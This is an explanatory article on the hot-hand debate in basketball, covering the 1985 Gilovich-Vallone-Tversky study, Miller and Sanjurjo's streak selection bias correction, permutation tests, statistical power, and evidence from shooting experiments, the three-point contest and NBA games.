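# Hot-hand experiments and how accurately the next outcome in a sequence can be predicted

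## What is a hot hand, and how is success at predicting one measured?

The hot hand is the supposed tendency of a performer who has just succeeded several times to succeed again more often than usual. The phrase comes from basketball, where players, coaches and fans widely believe that a shooter who has made a few baskets in a row is more likely to make the next one. Researchers have since applied the idea to other sports, casino gambling and financial markets. The idea entered psychology in 1985, when Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky published *The Hot Hand in Basketball*. The paper included a survey of the Philadelphia 76ers of the National Basketball Association (NBA), the top American professional league. On average, the respondents estimated that they made 62.5% of their shots after a hit and 49.5% after a miss.

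The 76ers believed that the outcome of their last shot made a difference of 13 percentage points to their chance of making the next. That is roughly the gap between the NBA's median three-point shooter and its best, which was 12 points in the 2015–16 season (Miller and Sanjurjo, 2018, *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*).

Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky then looked for the effect in shooting records, reported that they could not find it, and called the belief a cognitive illusion. Players never accepted this. Stephen Curry, who once sank 105 three-pointers in a row after a practice, said the researchers "don't know what they're talking about at all", according to the magazine Nautilus. He described being hot as "a tangible, physical sensation".

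People on both sides of the hot-hand debate tend to conflate several questions. Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, separate three: whether a player's shots depend on one another at all, how large and widespread the dependence is, and whether people overestimate it. One could also ask whether anyone can tell, before a particular shot, that it is more likely than usual to go in. A fan might be right that hot hands exist, and right about their average size, but still be very bad at spotting one. Surveys such as the one of the 76ers measure belief in the hot hand. Measuring the ability to spot one requires collecting people's predictions and counting how many come true.

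### The basic terms

Write H for a hit and M for a miss.

Trials are *independent* when earlier outcomes don't change the chances of later ones. If a player makes half of her shots and the shots are independent, her chance of making the next one is 50% whether she has just made three in a row (HHH) or missed three in a row (MMM). Ritzwoller and Romano test a slightly stronger condition, that shots are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which also requires the chance of making a shot to stay the same from the first shot to the last. A player who gradually tires violates this condition even if no shot influences the next.

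The *base rate* is the overall share of trials on which an outcome occurs. In HMHHMHHH the base rate of hits is six out of eight, or 75%.

A *streak* is several identical outcomes in a row, such as the four hits in MHHHHM. Researchers usually require at least three because, as Miller and Sanjurjo note, people typically perceive a streak from the third event on. Streaks can occur by chance alone. Three flips of a fair coin all come out the same one time in four, so a long record of flips contains many streaks even though the chance of heads is the same on every flip.

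*Serial correlation* is the correlation between each outcome and the one before it. HHHHMMMM and HMHMHMHM have the same base rate, 50%, but their serial correlations are 0.75 and −1. For hits and misses, serial correlation equals the hit rate after a hit minus the hit rate after a miss. In HHHHMMMM, three of the four hits are followed by another hit. The last miss has no next outcome, and none of the other three misses is followed by a hit, so the serial correlation is 0.75 − 0 = 0.75. The 76ers' beliefs about their own shooting imply a serial correlation of 0.13. Independent trials have a serial correlation of zero in the long run, though short records deviate from it.

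A *hot hand* is a raised chance of success during or after a run of successes by the same performer. By this definition, a player who makes 50% of her shots overall but 60% of those that follow three straight hits (HHH) has a hot hand. This is true whether the hits caused the improvement, say by raising her confidence, or she had already entered a good spell and the hits resulted from it.

The *hot hand fallacy* is believing in a hot hand when outcomes don't depend on earlier ones, or believing in a much stronger one than exists. Someone commits it if they see HHH from a player with independent shots and a 50% base rate, and then give her a 60% chance of making the next shot. So does someone who expects 80% after HHH from a player whose true rate rises to 55%. Evidence that hot hands exist therefore doesn't settle whether people's beliefs about them are accurate. Miller and Sanjurjo, who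 defend the belief, grant that people may hold it too strongly, but say they may also hold it too weakly.

The *gambler's fallacy* is the belief that a chance outcome becomes less likely after it has occurred several times in a row. For example, someone who sees a coin land heads three times in a row and thinks tails is due commits the gambler's fallacy, because the chance of heads is still 50%.

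### Three things one might try to predict

The two fallacies lead to opposite predictions from the same record, and which one people fall into seems to depend on what they think is producing the outcomes. In *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, Rao and Hastie (2020) found a bias toward expecting streaks to reverse only when the outcomes came from a bingo cage, a device for drawing balls at random, with a precise and unchanging base rate of 50%. The published version (2023) covers six experiments in which participants watched sequences of eight outcomes from a random device, a person pursuing a goal or a financial market.

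The best possible accuracy also depends on the source of the sequence. An observer predicting a performer's next attempt may have useful information, because players differ in ability, tire, shoot from different distances, and may have hot hands. Nobody knows in advance how much of this they can detect, which is why experiments on the question are interesting.

Past outcomes of a fair coin or an honest roulette wheel contain no pattern that helps predict the next one. On coin flips, always saying "heads", always betting against the last streak and choosing at random all have an expected *prediction rate* (the share of predictions that turn out correct) of 50%. Experiments in which people predict chance devices can reveal a great deal about what people believe, but they can't measure skill at prediction.

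People who try to produce a random sequence tend to fall into habits that a predictor can learn. In a key-press game, for instance, a program guesses which of two keys a person will press next. A high score for the program is evidence about the player's habits. It is not evidence about whether basketball players get hot or whether anyone can foresee a coin flip.

A prediction rate from one of these tasks can't be used to judge performance on another. A rate of 60% over thousands of coin flips would suggest a biased coin or a record-keeping mistake. For someone watching a good free-throw shooter, the same rate would be worse than they could get by predicting a make every time.

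### Why a prediction rate needs a chance rate

A free throw is an unguarded shot from a fixed line, and NBA players make about 75% of them. Someone who predicts a hit before every free throw by a 75% shooter is right 75% of the time, without watching or knowing anything about streaks. A raw prediction rate is therefore meaningful only when compared with the *chance rate*, the prediction rate of someone who has no information about individual trials.

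Meteorologists faced the same problem a century before psychologists did. In 1884, Sergeant Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of his experimental tornado forecasts, which Murphy describes in *The Finley Affair* (1996). The forecasts were right 96.6% of the time, but because tornadoes are rare, always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

Finley's tornado warnings did carry information, even though he would have been right more often if he had issued none. Someone who issued the same number of warnings at random would have been correct about 94.7% of the time. Finley's score was a little over a third of the way from there to 100%, which CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from an Australian weather and climate research center, reports as a 36% improvement over random chance.

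The example also shows that the chance rate depends on how often the predictor says each thing. Some algebra makes this precise, and it gives a conversion that is useful for every experiment on the subject. Suppose a share *q* of someone's predictions are "hit". Let *a* be the rate at which hits follow "hit" predictions, and *b* the rate at which hits follow "miss" predictions. The "hit" predictions come true at rate *a*. The "miss" predictions come true when the player misses, which happens at rate 1 − *b*. Altogether:

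prediction rate = *qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*)

For a predictor with no information about individual shots, *a* and *b* both equal the base rate, because the shots he picks as likely hits are no better than the others. With a 75% shooter, he scores 75% if he always says "hit". If he says "hit" at random three-quarters of the time, to match the shooter, he scores 62.5%, and if he says it half of the time, he scores 50%. Real predictions should usually be compared with the highest of these scores, which comes from always naming the more common outcome, because anyone who knows the base rate can achieve it. Comparing them with a random guesser who says "hit" as often as the real predictor does tests only whether the predictions carry any information.

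When *q* is one half, the formula reduces to 50% plus half the gap between *a* and *b*. For other values of *q*, a predictor's advantage over someone who says "hit" just as often but at random is 2*q*(1 − *q*) times the gap, which is never more than half the gap.

The same predictive success can look large or small depending on how it is measured, and this has caused confusion. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky had players bet on upcoming shots and concluded that the bettors could not predict them. Reanalyzing the bets, Miller and Sanjurjo found that players shot about 7 percentage points better when the bettor had predicted a hit than when the bettor had predicted a miss. Ritzwoller and Romano cite the same reanalysis for an average correlation of 0.07 between bets and outcomes. If half of the bets were on a hit, the 7-point gap corresponds to a prediction rate of 53.5%, or 3.5 points above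 chance. These three figures describe about the same result, but the correlation and the prediction rate look negligible, while a 7-point difference in shooting percentage would matter to a coach. In *A Visible (Hot) Hand?* (2018), Miller and Sanjurjo attribute the original study's negative conclusion to misinterpreted effect sizes and to tests too weak to detect the effect.

The conversion also shows how little a hot hand would help a predictor, even one as large as people imagine. Suppose the 76ers were exactly right about themselves, at 62.5% after a hit and 49.5% after a miss. Those figures imply a long-run base rate of about 56.9%. An observer who knew this would do best to predict a hit after every hit and a miss after every miss, and would be right 57.3% of the time. Predicting a hit every time would be right 56.9% of the time. The 13-point hot hand would improve the observer's accuracy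 by less than half a point, because the shot after a miss is nearly a toss-up.

Using the last shot to predict the next would help more with a shooter whose hit rate was well above 50% after a hit and well below 50% after a miss. In the 1985 study, a hundred basketball fans also estimated these rates for a hypothetical player who makes half of his shots. Ritzwoller and Romano report average answers of 61% after a hit and 42% after a miss. If those numbers described a real player, and about half of his shots came after a hit, predicting a hit after each hit and a miss after each miss would be right 59.5% of the time. For a hypothetical 70% free-throw shooter, the fans' average answers were 74% and 66%. Both are above 50%, so a fan who believed them should always predict a hit, and would be right 70% of the time whether or not the hot hand was real.

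The fans' numbers are an imperfect measure of belief. Ritzwoller and Romano object that answers about hypothetical players are prone to bias, and that asking separately about shots after a hit and shots after a miss may itself suggest that the two should differ. But hit-or-miss predictions also have a weakness, which the two researchers describe in the same paper when discussing the bets. A person who thinks the chance of a hit is 51% and a person who thinks it is 90% will both say "hit" and get the same score, so a prediction rate can't show which of them has the better idea of how strong the hot hand is. To measure that, Ritzwoller and Romano recommend asking observers for a probability before each shot and paying them according to how close they come.

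### How many predictions it takes

Luck also affects a prediction rate. The usual measure of this luck is the standard error, the typical distance between the rate in a sample and the same predictor's long-run rate. For a long-run rate *r* and *n* predictions, it is the square root of *r*(1 − *r*)/*n*, if each prediction's success is independent of the others. Near 50%, this is 50 percentage points divided by the square root of *n*, or about 16 points for 10 predictions, 5 for 100 and 3.5 for 200.

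About two-thirds of samples land within one standard error of the long-run rate, and about 95% land within two. A person who guesses at 10 coin flips has about a 17% chance of getting seven or more right. The chance of getting 60 or more right out of 100 is only about 3%, even though 60% is a lower score than 70%.

One hundred predictions are too few to detect the modest effects in this field. A true success rate of 53.5% is less than one standard error above the 50% expected from guessing after 100 predictions, and it takes about 800 for the gap to reach two standard errors. An experimenter can reach that number by pooling predictions across people. The controlled shooting experiment of 1985 had 26 players, nearly all of whom took 100 shots. One prediction per shot gives some 2,500 predictions and a standard error of about 1 point, which is small enough to distinguish a rate of 53.5% clearly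 from guessing.

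## How did the 1985 study test for streaks, and what was wrong with the test?

Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky looked for the hot hand in three sets of shooting records. They used the field goals (all shots except free throws) of nine Philadelphia 76ers from 48 home games in the 1980–81 season, the free throws of nine Boston Celtics over two seasons, and the results of their own experiment with 26 players from Cornell University's men's and women's teams.

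The professional records were poorly suited to testing for streaks. The 76ers shot worse after several hits in a row, but opponents guard a hot shooter more closely, and he may attempt harder shots. According to Miller and Sanjurjo, the drop disappeared in later studies that controlled even partly for defensive pressure and shot location. Free throws are unguarded, but they mostly come in pairs. The Celtics' records could therefore show only whether players shot better after making one free throw, which few fans would consider enough to call a player hot.

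The Cornell experiment avoided these problems. The researchers found a distance from which each player made about half of their shots, and marked an arc at that distance on each side of the basket. Players moved along the arcs after every shot, with nobody defending and a little money at stake. Twenty-three players took 100 shots each, and three men took 90, 75 and 50, for a total of 2,515 shots. Both sides in the later dispute treat this experiment as the study's main evidence.

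The researchers computed each player's hit rate after one, two and three hits in a row, and after one, two and three misses in a row. "After three hits" includes shots that followed a longer run, so in HHHHM both the fourth and the fifth shot count. On average, the players hit 49% of their shots after three hits and 45% after three misses. The researchers then calculated each player's *gap*, the hit rate after three hits minus the hit rate after three misses, and tested whether the average gap was further from zero than luck would explain. It was not, since a true average of zero would still produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about half the time.

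The researchers also counted runs, measured serial correlation and checked whether players' hit rates varied more from one block of four shots to the next than chance would predict. After these tests, they still concluded that shooting was "analogous to coin tossing" and that the hot hand was an illusion.

This was the academic consensus for three decades. In 2015 two economists, Miller and Sanjurjo, circulated a paper arguing that the 1985 researchers were wrong to compare the average gap with zero. A player with no hot hand should be expected to show a negative gap.

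### Three flips of a coin

Suppose someone flips a fair coin three times. Whenever a flip lands heads, she writes down the result of the next flip. She then calculates the share of her recorded results that are heads. Nearly everyone Miller and Sanjurjo asked about this sort of procedure expected that share to be one half on average. There are only eight possible sequences, so the average is easy to check.

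| Sequence | Results she writes down | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The eight sequences are equally likely. In two of them she writes nothing down, because no flip follows a head. The average share of heads over the other six is (0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1/2 + 1)/6, which is 5/12, or about 42%.

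The coin is still fair, and its flips are still independent. She writes down eight results across all the sequences, and four of them are heads, as expected. The 5/12 appears only because she computes a share for each sequence before averaging the shares. HHH supplies two heads but has the same weight in that average as THT, which supplies one tail.

This matters because recorded heads tend to be in sequences with more entries, where each entry counts for less. She writes down the flip after a recorded head, unless the sequence is over, but not the flip after a recorded tail. In the table, the four heads have a total weight of 2.5 sequences and the four tails have 3.5, so the heads' share is 2.5 out of 6, which is 5/12 again.

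Miller and Sanjurjo call this *streak selection bias*. They proved that it occurs in any fixed-length sequence of independent trials with a constant chance of success, if the sequence is long enough for at least two trials to follow the first possible streak. The bias would disappear if the coin flipper decided in advance how many results to write down, say twenty, and kept flipping until she had them, because every result would then carry the same weight.

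The two economists also turn the bias into a bet. A ticket costs $5. The seller flips a fair coin four times and records each flip that follows a head. The ticket pays $10 if more than half of the recorded flips are heads and nothing if fewer than half are. If exactly half are heads, or if there is nothing to record, the seller starts again. The ticket is worth $4, not the $5 it appears to be worth, because only four of the ten sequences that settle the bet are winners.

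### Why longer streaks make it worse

Rinott and Bar-Hillel (2015) give a shorter argument for the same result in *Comments on a "Hot Hand" Paper by Miller and Sanjurjo (2015)*. If you pick at random one of the heads among the first *n* − 1 flips in a sequence of *n*, the chance that the next flip is also heads equals the expected share of heads after heads.

Suppose there are *i* heads among those *n* − 1 flips. With probability 1/(*n* − 1), the head picked is the last of them. The next flip is then the final one, which lands heads with its usual probability *p*. Otherwise the next flip is one of the other *n* − 2, and only *i* − 1 of those are heads, because the head picked can't follow itself. It is like drawing a red card from a deck and then asking for the chance that another card from the same deck is red. Averaging over all possible values of *i* gives

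expected share = *p*/(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)) − *q*/(*n* − 1), where *q* = 1 − *p*.

For a fair coin, the expected proportion of heads after a head is 5/12 with three flips, 0.405 with four and 0.495 with a hundred. So in a sequence as long as the Cornell players', the bias after a single head is half a percentage point, which is too small to matter.

After three hits, a fourth hit guarantees that the next shot also follows three hits. A miss excludes the next three shots, because the player needs three new hits before another shot can qualify. Hits that follow a streak therefore tend to share their sequence with more qualifying shots than misses do, and this difference is much larger for longer streaks. The bias lowers the hit rate after hits and raises it after misses, so the bias in the difference between the two rates is about twice the bias in either one.

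Ritzwoller and Romano simulated 100,000 sequences of 100 fair coin flips and found these average errors, in percentage points:

| Streak length | Rate after hits, minus overall rate | Rate after hits, minus rate after misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| 2 | −1.6 | −3.2 |
| 3 | −4.1 | −8.0 |
| 4 | −9.0 | −17.7 |

Miller and Sanjurjo also derived an approximation for the bias. For a 50% shooter who takes *n* shots, the expected gap after streaks of length *k* is about −(2^*k* − 1)/*n*. Each extra shot in the streak roughly doubles the bias, and doubling the number of shots roughly halves it. With streaks of three and 100 shots, the approximation gives −7 points, compared with −8 in the simulation. They calculate that a steady 50% shooter who takes only 40 shots has an expected gap of −20 points.

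Rinott and Bar-Hillel point out that statisticians already knew ratios of this kind can be biased, but they credit Miller and Sanjurjo with working out the direction of the bias, which here hides a hot hand.

### The Cornell data after correction

For a steady 50% shooter who takes 100 shots, the hit rate after three hits is expected to be 8 percentage points lower than the hit rate after three misses. The Cornell players hit 49% after three hits and 45% after three misses, a difference of +4 points, which is about 12 points above the difference expected by chance. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected every player's difference for this bias and repeated the 1985 test, the result was statistically significant (p < 0.05).

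That simple version treats everyone as a 50% shooter, but the players' hit rates ranged from 25% to 61%. So Miller and Sanjurjo also calculated the bias separately for each player, using his or her own hit rate and number of shots. For the man who took only 50 shots, the correction raised the gap from 7 points to 24. Most of the other corrections were 8 to 10 points. The 25% shooter never took a shot after three straight hits, so the gap can be measured only for the other 25 players.

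The average gap across those 25 players was 3 points before correction and 13 points after it, with a standard error of 4.7 (p < 0.01). The corrected gap was positive for 19 of the 25. Five players had individually significant gaps, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

This 13-point gap is different from the 13-point difference that the 76ers believed in. It compares shots after three hits with shots after three misses, while the 76ers' figure compared shots after one hit with shots after one miss. The estimate is also imprecise, since two standard errors either side of 13 gives a range from about 4 points, a modest effect, to about 22, a very large one. The gaps for individual players are based on very few shots. One man's 0% rate after three hits came from three shots.

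Ten of the 13 points come from the correction and only three from the raw data, but another method gives a similar answer. Miller and Sanjurjo pooled all the players' shots after three hits, and all their shots after three misses, and compared the two hit rates. This nearly eliminates the bias, because it is like counting flips in the coin table instead of averaging sequences. The gap was 17 points, with a standard error of 3.7. However, good shooters supply more of the shots that follow three hits, so the gap partly reflects differences between players. Adjusting for each player's overall level brings the selection bias back. After correcting for both the player differences and the selection bias, they got 13.9 points, with a standard error of 5.8.

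The corrected gap was smaller for other streak lengths, at 5.4 points for streaks of two (standard error 3) and 10 points for streaks of four (standard error 6.9). Miller and Sanjurjo expect a smaller figure for short streaks because anybody can make two shots in a row by luck, so doing it is weak evidence that a player is hot.

Miller and Sanjurjo apply the same reasoning to streaks of three. If a player's hot spells come and go for reasons the record doesn't show, some shots after three hits come from players who were merely lucky, and some hot shots come after a miss. This makes the measured gap smaller than the true difference between being hot and not, so they call their estimate conservative. The argument is sound if players do have such spells, but the experiment was partly meant to test whether they do.

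### Testing by shuffling the shots

A *permutation test* avoids the bias, so researchers don't have to calculate it. If a player's shots are independent and her ability stays constant, every ordering of her hits and misses is equally likely. The test compares her actual sequence with the other orderings of the same shots.

Suppose a player shoots HHHMMM. She made two of the three shots that followed a hit and neither of the two that followed a miss, so her gap for streaks of one is 67 points. This large gap isn't strong evidence of streakiness, because three hits and three misses can be arranged in only 20 ways, and one other arrangement, MMMHHH, has an equally large gap. A steady shooter who made three of six shots would therefore look at least this streaky two times in 20, which gives the test a p-value of 10%.

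Averaged over all 20 arrangements, the gap is −20 points. The shuffled records have the same selection bias as the real one, so it is fair to compare the real record with them. The 1985 test instead compared biased gaps with zero.

A player who makes 50 of 100 shots could have made them in more than 10^29 different orders. Miller and Sanjurjo used a formula to calculate the exact distribution of gaps, while Ritzwoller and Romano had a computer draw 100,000 random shuffles. To test the whole team, one shuffles each player's shots separately, averages the players' gaps, and repeats.

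Ritzwoller and Romano also proved that permutation tests are the only tests of this hypothesis whose false-alarm rate always exactly matches the intended rate. They simulated a steady 50% shooter and tested for streaks of three without correcting for the bias. The test should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time but did so only 2% of the time, so a test like this is too likely to miss a real hot hand.

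For the Cornell players as a group, Miller and Sanjurjo's permutation test agreed with their corrected estimate (p < 0.01). Ritzwoller and Romano got p-values of 0.146 for streaks of one, 0.040 for two, 0.004 for three and 0.072 for four. The evidence that the shots did not behave like coin tosses is therefore good for streaks of three, the length that both the 1985 study and its critics emphasized, and weaker for the other lengths.

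### Were the samples large enough for the bias not to matter?

Gilovich replied that the samples in his study were "fairly large" and that he didn't believe the bias changed the original conclusions. A 2015 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *hey guess what there really is a hot hand*, had already endorsed the reanalysis, and a 2017 post there, *gilovich doubles hot hand denial*, calls Gilovich's defense a mathematical error.

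The 2015 blog post *Explaining to Gilovich about the hot hand* explains that the bias depends on the number of shots per player, not the total number of shots. The 1985 test computed a gap for each player and then averaged the gaps. With 26 steady players taking 100 shots each, the average would be about −8 percentage points. With 2,600 such players, it would be very close to −8, because adding players makes the estimate more precise without reducing the bias. By Ritzwoller and Romano's approximation, each player would have to take about 700 shots to reduce the bias for streaks of three to one percentage point.

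The same post explains why even a small bias can matter. In 1,000 shots by 50% shooters, half taken after a hit and half after a miss, the standard error of the difference between the two hit rates is about 3 percentage points. A true difference of 5 points would therefore be hard to detect, and a bias that reduced the measured difference by 2 points would make it nearly impossible to detect.

Gilovich's defense of the study is more plausible for the 76ers data, because a regular player takes far more than 100 shots in 48 games. But opposing defenders distort those records. His argument fails for the Cornell experiment, which was designed to avoid that problem.

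Rinott and Bar-Hillel sent their note to Gilovich and to Miller and Sanjurjo for comment. They fully accept the mathematics, and their own simulation confirmed that the corrections to the Cornell data were accurate. They also checked the count of 19 positive gaps among 25 players, which would be very unlikely if each gap were equally likely to be positive or negative (p < 0.01). But they decline to say whether the hot hand is real. They argue that people attribute hot hands to particular players, so a result for the group hardly settles the matter. Their note achieved its aim of making the bias easier to understand and accept. The more serious disagreement is about whether enough evidence remains after the correction.

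### How much depends on one shooter?

Ritzwoller and Romano also accept that the bias exists, but they object that the Cornell evidence comes largely from one man, Shooter 109 in the data set. He missed his first nine shots. Soon afterward he made 16 out of 17, then missed 15 out of 18, then made 16 in a row.

Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky noticed Shooter 109's result but remarked that one significant result among 26 players was to be expected by chance. This is true of a result that barely reaches the usual 5% threshold, since the chance that at least one of 26 steady players will reach it is about 74%. But Shooter 109's p-value for streaks of one was 0.0001, and the chance that any of 26 steady players would produce a result that extreme is about a quarter of one percent. Ritzwoller and Romano conclude that his result is strong evidence that some players are streaky some of the time. If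 they are right, the claim that shooting is like coin tossing is false for at least one player in the original study.

They found much weaker evidence of streaks among the other players. After they adjusted for having tested 26 people, only Shooter 109's record consistently counted as non-random. When they removed him and repeated the team tests for streaks of one to four, only the gap for streaks of three was still significant at the 5% level. They write that the evidence for positive dependence "appears to be confined" to him.

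The evidence for streaks of three is weaker without one exceptional shooter, but it doesn't disappear. Miller and Sanjurjo's table includes a man with the same corrected gap as Shooter 109, 56 points, who made 83% of his 30 shots after three hits and 35% of his 20 shots after three misses. Removing him lowers the average corrected gap from 13 points to about 11. Of the other 24 players, 18 have positive gaps, and a count that high would occur only about 1% of the time if positive and negative gaps were equally likely.

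Failing to detect a hot hand in the others also doesn't show that they lacked one, as Ritzwoller and Romano point out. Their most important finding is probably about the experiment's *statistical power*, which is its chance of detecting a hot hand of realistic size.

Ritzwoller and Romano based their estimate of a realistic streak effect on how much NBA players differ in field-goal percentage. Half the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles is 3.8 percentage points. They then assumed that half of all players are streaky, and that a streaky player's hit rate rises from 50% to 53.8% after three hits and falls to 46.2% after three misses. The gap between those two rates is 7.6 points for a streaky player and averages 3.8 points across all players. They consider this assumption generous.

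An average gap of 3.8 points is smaller than the Cornell experiment's standard error of 4.7. By Ritzwoller and Romano's formula, a permutation test on as many shots as the Cornell players took would detect such a gap only about one time in four. An 80% chance of detecting it would require around 17,000 shots, nearly seven times as many. None of the other controlled shooting experiments they examined had adequate power to detect a gap of this size either.

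Whether the experiment had enough power depends on how much a player's ability can plausibly change within a session. If the true average gap were 13 points, an experiment with a standard error of 4.7 points would detect it nearly nine times in ten. Ritzwoller and Romano assume that ability varies less within a session than it does between NBA players. This assumption seems sensible, but someone who expects larger changes can reasonably be less pessimistic about the experiment's power.

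Low power is also a reason to doubt that 13 points is a good estimate of the size of the hot hand. With a standard error of 4.7, a gap has to be nearly 8 points to be significant in a one-sided test. If the true average were 3.8, every significant result would be at least twice the true value. Miller and Sanjurjo argue that unobserved hot spells make their estimate too small, but 2,515 shots are too few to show which error is bigger.

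Ritzwoller and Romano say that their result "cuts both ways", since the data can't establish that the hot hand is large or that it is small. The result especially weakens the 1985 study's conclusion. If the Cornell players had the hot hand that Ritzwoller and Romano imagine, selection bias would have more than canceled it, and the 1985 method would, on average, have shown them shooting about 4 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses.

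## How large is the hot hand in other experiments and in real games?

The Cornell experiment had too few shots to measure the hot hand precisely, so its corrected gap of 13 percentage points could easily be much too high or too low. Researchers have also measured the gap in other shooting experiments and in the NBA's three-point contest.

Avugos, Bar-Eli, Ritov and Sher closely replicated the Cornell experiment in 2013 with Olympic players, who took only 40 shots each. The players made about 52% of their shots after three hits and 54% after three misses, a gap of −2 percentage points. But streak selection bias alone gives a steady 50% shooter an expected gap of −20 points over 40 shots, so Miller and Sanjurjo put the corrected gap at about +18. In another part of the study, where players rated their confidence before every shot, the same correction changed the gap from −9 to +11. These figures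 are rough because Avugos and colleagues declined to share their raw data, so Miller and Sanjurjo had to work from the published averages.

Miller and Sanjurjo (2014), in *A Cold Shower for the Hot Hand Fallacy*, ran their own experiment with eight semi-professional players in Spain. Each session had 300 shots, three times as many as at Cornell, and a second round of sessions followed six months later. Unlike the Cornell players, they did not bet on themselves or change position after every shot. Miller and Sanjurjo also reanalyzed a 1979 experiment by Jagacinski, Newell and Isaac, in which six players each took nine sessions of 60 shots. Nobody writing about the hot hand had cited that experiment until Gilovich pointed it out to the two economists.

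The three-point contest falls between an experiment and a game. Contestants have 60 seconds to shoot 25 balls, five from each of five racks around the three-point line. Nobody defends, but there is a crowd, a television audience and prize money. Koehler and Conley reported in 2003 that they found no hot hand in four of these contests, but their tests had the same bias as the 1985 study. For *Is it a Fallacy to Believe in the Hot Hand* (2015), Miller and Sanjurjo collected television recordings going back to the first contest in 1986. Of the 33 players with at least 100 shots, 28 shot better than usual after three or more hits in a row. Eight had individually significant hot hands, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

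The table shows the average hit rate after three hits minus the average hit rate after three misses, corrected for streak selection bias.

| Setting | Players | Shots per player | Corrected gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avugos and colleagues | Olympic players | 40 | about +18 |
| Cornell experiment | 26 college players | 100 for most | +13 |
| Three-point contest | 33 NBA players | 100 or more | +8 |
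| Jagacinski and colleagues | 6 | 540 | +7 |
| Miller and Sanjurjo's own experiment | 8 semi-professionals | 900 or more | +4 |

The gap shrinks as the number of shots per player grows. The two largest estimates also depend most on the correction. With 900 shots from one player, treated as a single record, the bias is less than a point, so the correction can't account for most of the +4 in the last row.

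The estimate is still imprecise. A 50% shooter takes only about one in eight shots after three straight hits, and about as many after three straight misses. For eight such players with 900 shots each, the standard error of the average gap is about 2.4 points, so the true figure could be from zero to nearly 9 points. The estimate is close to the 3.8 points that Ritzwoller and Romano considered a realistic average.

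The average also combines very different players. The hottest shooter in the first round of the Spanish experiment, whom Miller and Sanjurjo call RC, completed six sessions of 300 shots. He had a hot hand in nearly all of them, including the ones six months later. His first result alone would be weak evidence, since one of the eight players had to be the hottest, but the later sessions were a fresh test. One of Jagacinski's players was similarly consistent over nine sessions. Many other players in these experiments shot worse after recent success.

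In *A Cold Shower for the Hot Hand Fallacy*, the published version of the study, Miller and Sanjurjo (2024) acknowledge that the reversal of the 1985 result had relied largely on one statistic and on data too sparse to test individuals. The repeated sessions are better evidence that particular people get hot than any of the Cornell data.

### Does the hot hand survive a change of position?

Lantis and Nesson (2021), in *The Hot Hand in the NBA 3-Point Contest*, used the contest recordings to study what happens when a player moves to the next rack. They analyzed 9,160 shots, adjusting for each contestant's shooting percentage so that differences between good and bad shooters would not look like streaks. Overall, contestants were 5 to 6 percentage points more likely to make a shot if they had made the previous one.

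All of this effect came from consecutive shots at the same rack, where a make raised the chance of making the next shot by 4.9 to 9.5 percentage points, depending on which ball it was. On the first shot from a new rack, players did 2 points worse after a make, but the difference was not significant. There were roughly 1,500 such shots, which implies a standard error of about 2.6 points. An effect of 3 points carrying over from one rack to the next is therefore still possible, but an effect of 7 points, the average within a rack, is not.

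The order of the hits and misses is informative too. Compared with a player who has just missed three shots at a rack, Lantis and Nesson found these differences in the chance of making the next one:

| Last three shots | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| miss, miss, hit | +5.6 |
| miss, hit, hit | +7.9 |
| hit, hit, hit | +8.1 |
| hit, hit, miss | no reliable difference |

If players had hot spells lasting many shots, they should be more likely to make the next shot after two hits and a miss than after three misses. The pattern looks more like a player repeating a movement that has just worked, and losing it as soon as he misses or has to move his feet.

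Miller and Sanjurjo later analyzed the same contests and found the opposite pattern, with the largest estimates on the first two shots at each rack. Lantis and Nesson attribute this partly to the analysis counting the first three shots of every round as "not on a streak", since those shots can't follow a streak of three. Players shoot worse at the start of a round, so including those shots makes shooting after a streak look better by comparison. But dropping them only reduced the estimate for the first shot at a rack from almost 9 points to about 5.

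The Cornell results also fit poorly with the idea that the hot hand depends on standing still. The Cornell players moved after every shot, and their corrected gap was three times that of the Spanish players, who did not. Either a hot hand can continue after a player changes position, or much of the Cornell gap was luck.

### Why are games harder to read?

In a game, a player's next shot may come several minutes after the last one, from another part of the court and against a different defender. Lantis and Nesson also studied NBA games and found that a player who has just scored is more likely to take his team's next shot, and takes it sooner and from farther away. Opponents are then more likely to call a time-out, make a substitution, give him a new defender or guard him more closely.

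These reactions can hide a hot hand completely. If a hot player becomes 5 percentage points more likely to make any given shot but starts attempting shots that are 5 points harder, his hit rate doesn't change.

McNair, Margolin and colleagues (2020), in *The Hot Hand and Its Effect on the NBA*, analyzed more than 205,000 shots from the 2014–15 season without adjusting for shot difficulty. Players made 44.8% of their shots after a make and 45.5% after a miss. The researchers found few significant changes in players' and defenders' behavior, so they doubt that such reactions explain the lack of a hot hand. Almost exactly as many players took longer shots after a make as took longer shots after a miss.

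Their evidence that defenders react to a made shot is stronger. Defenders stood closer to 175 of the 281 players after a make and to the other 106 after a miss. Few of the individual differences were statistically significant, but if defenders ignored the last shot, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The comparison covers only the previous shot, and defenders may react more strongly after three or four makes in a row.

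### Adjusting for the difficulty of each shot

Bocskocsky, Ezekowitz and Stein (2014) tried to remove the problem by estimating how likely each shot was to go in, given its distance, the defenders and other circumstances. They defined a player's "heat" as his actual hit rate over his last few shots minus the rate expected from the difficulty of those shots. By this measure, hot players did slightly better on their next shot than expected from its difficulty. Miller and Sanjurjo describe these controls as the most extensive available for game data at the time.

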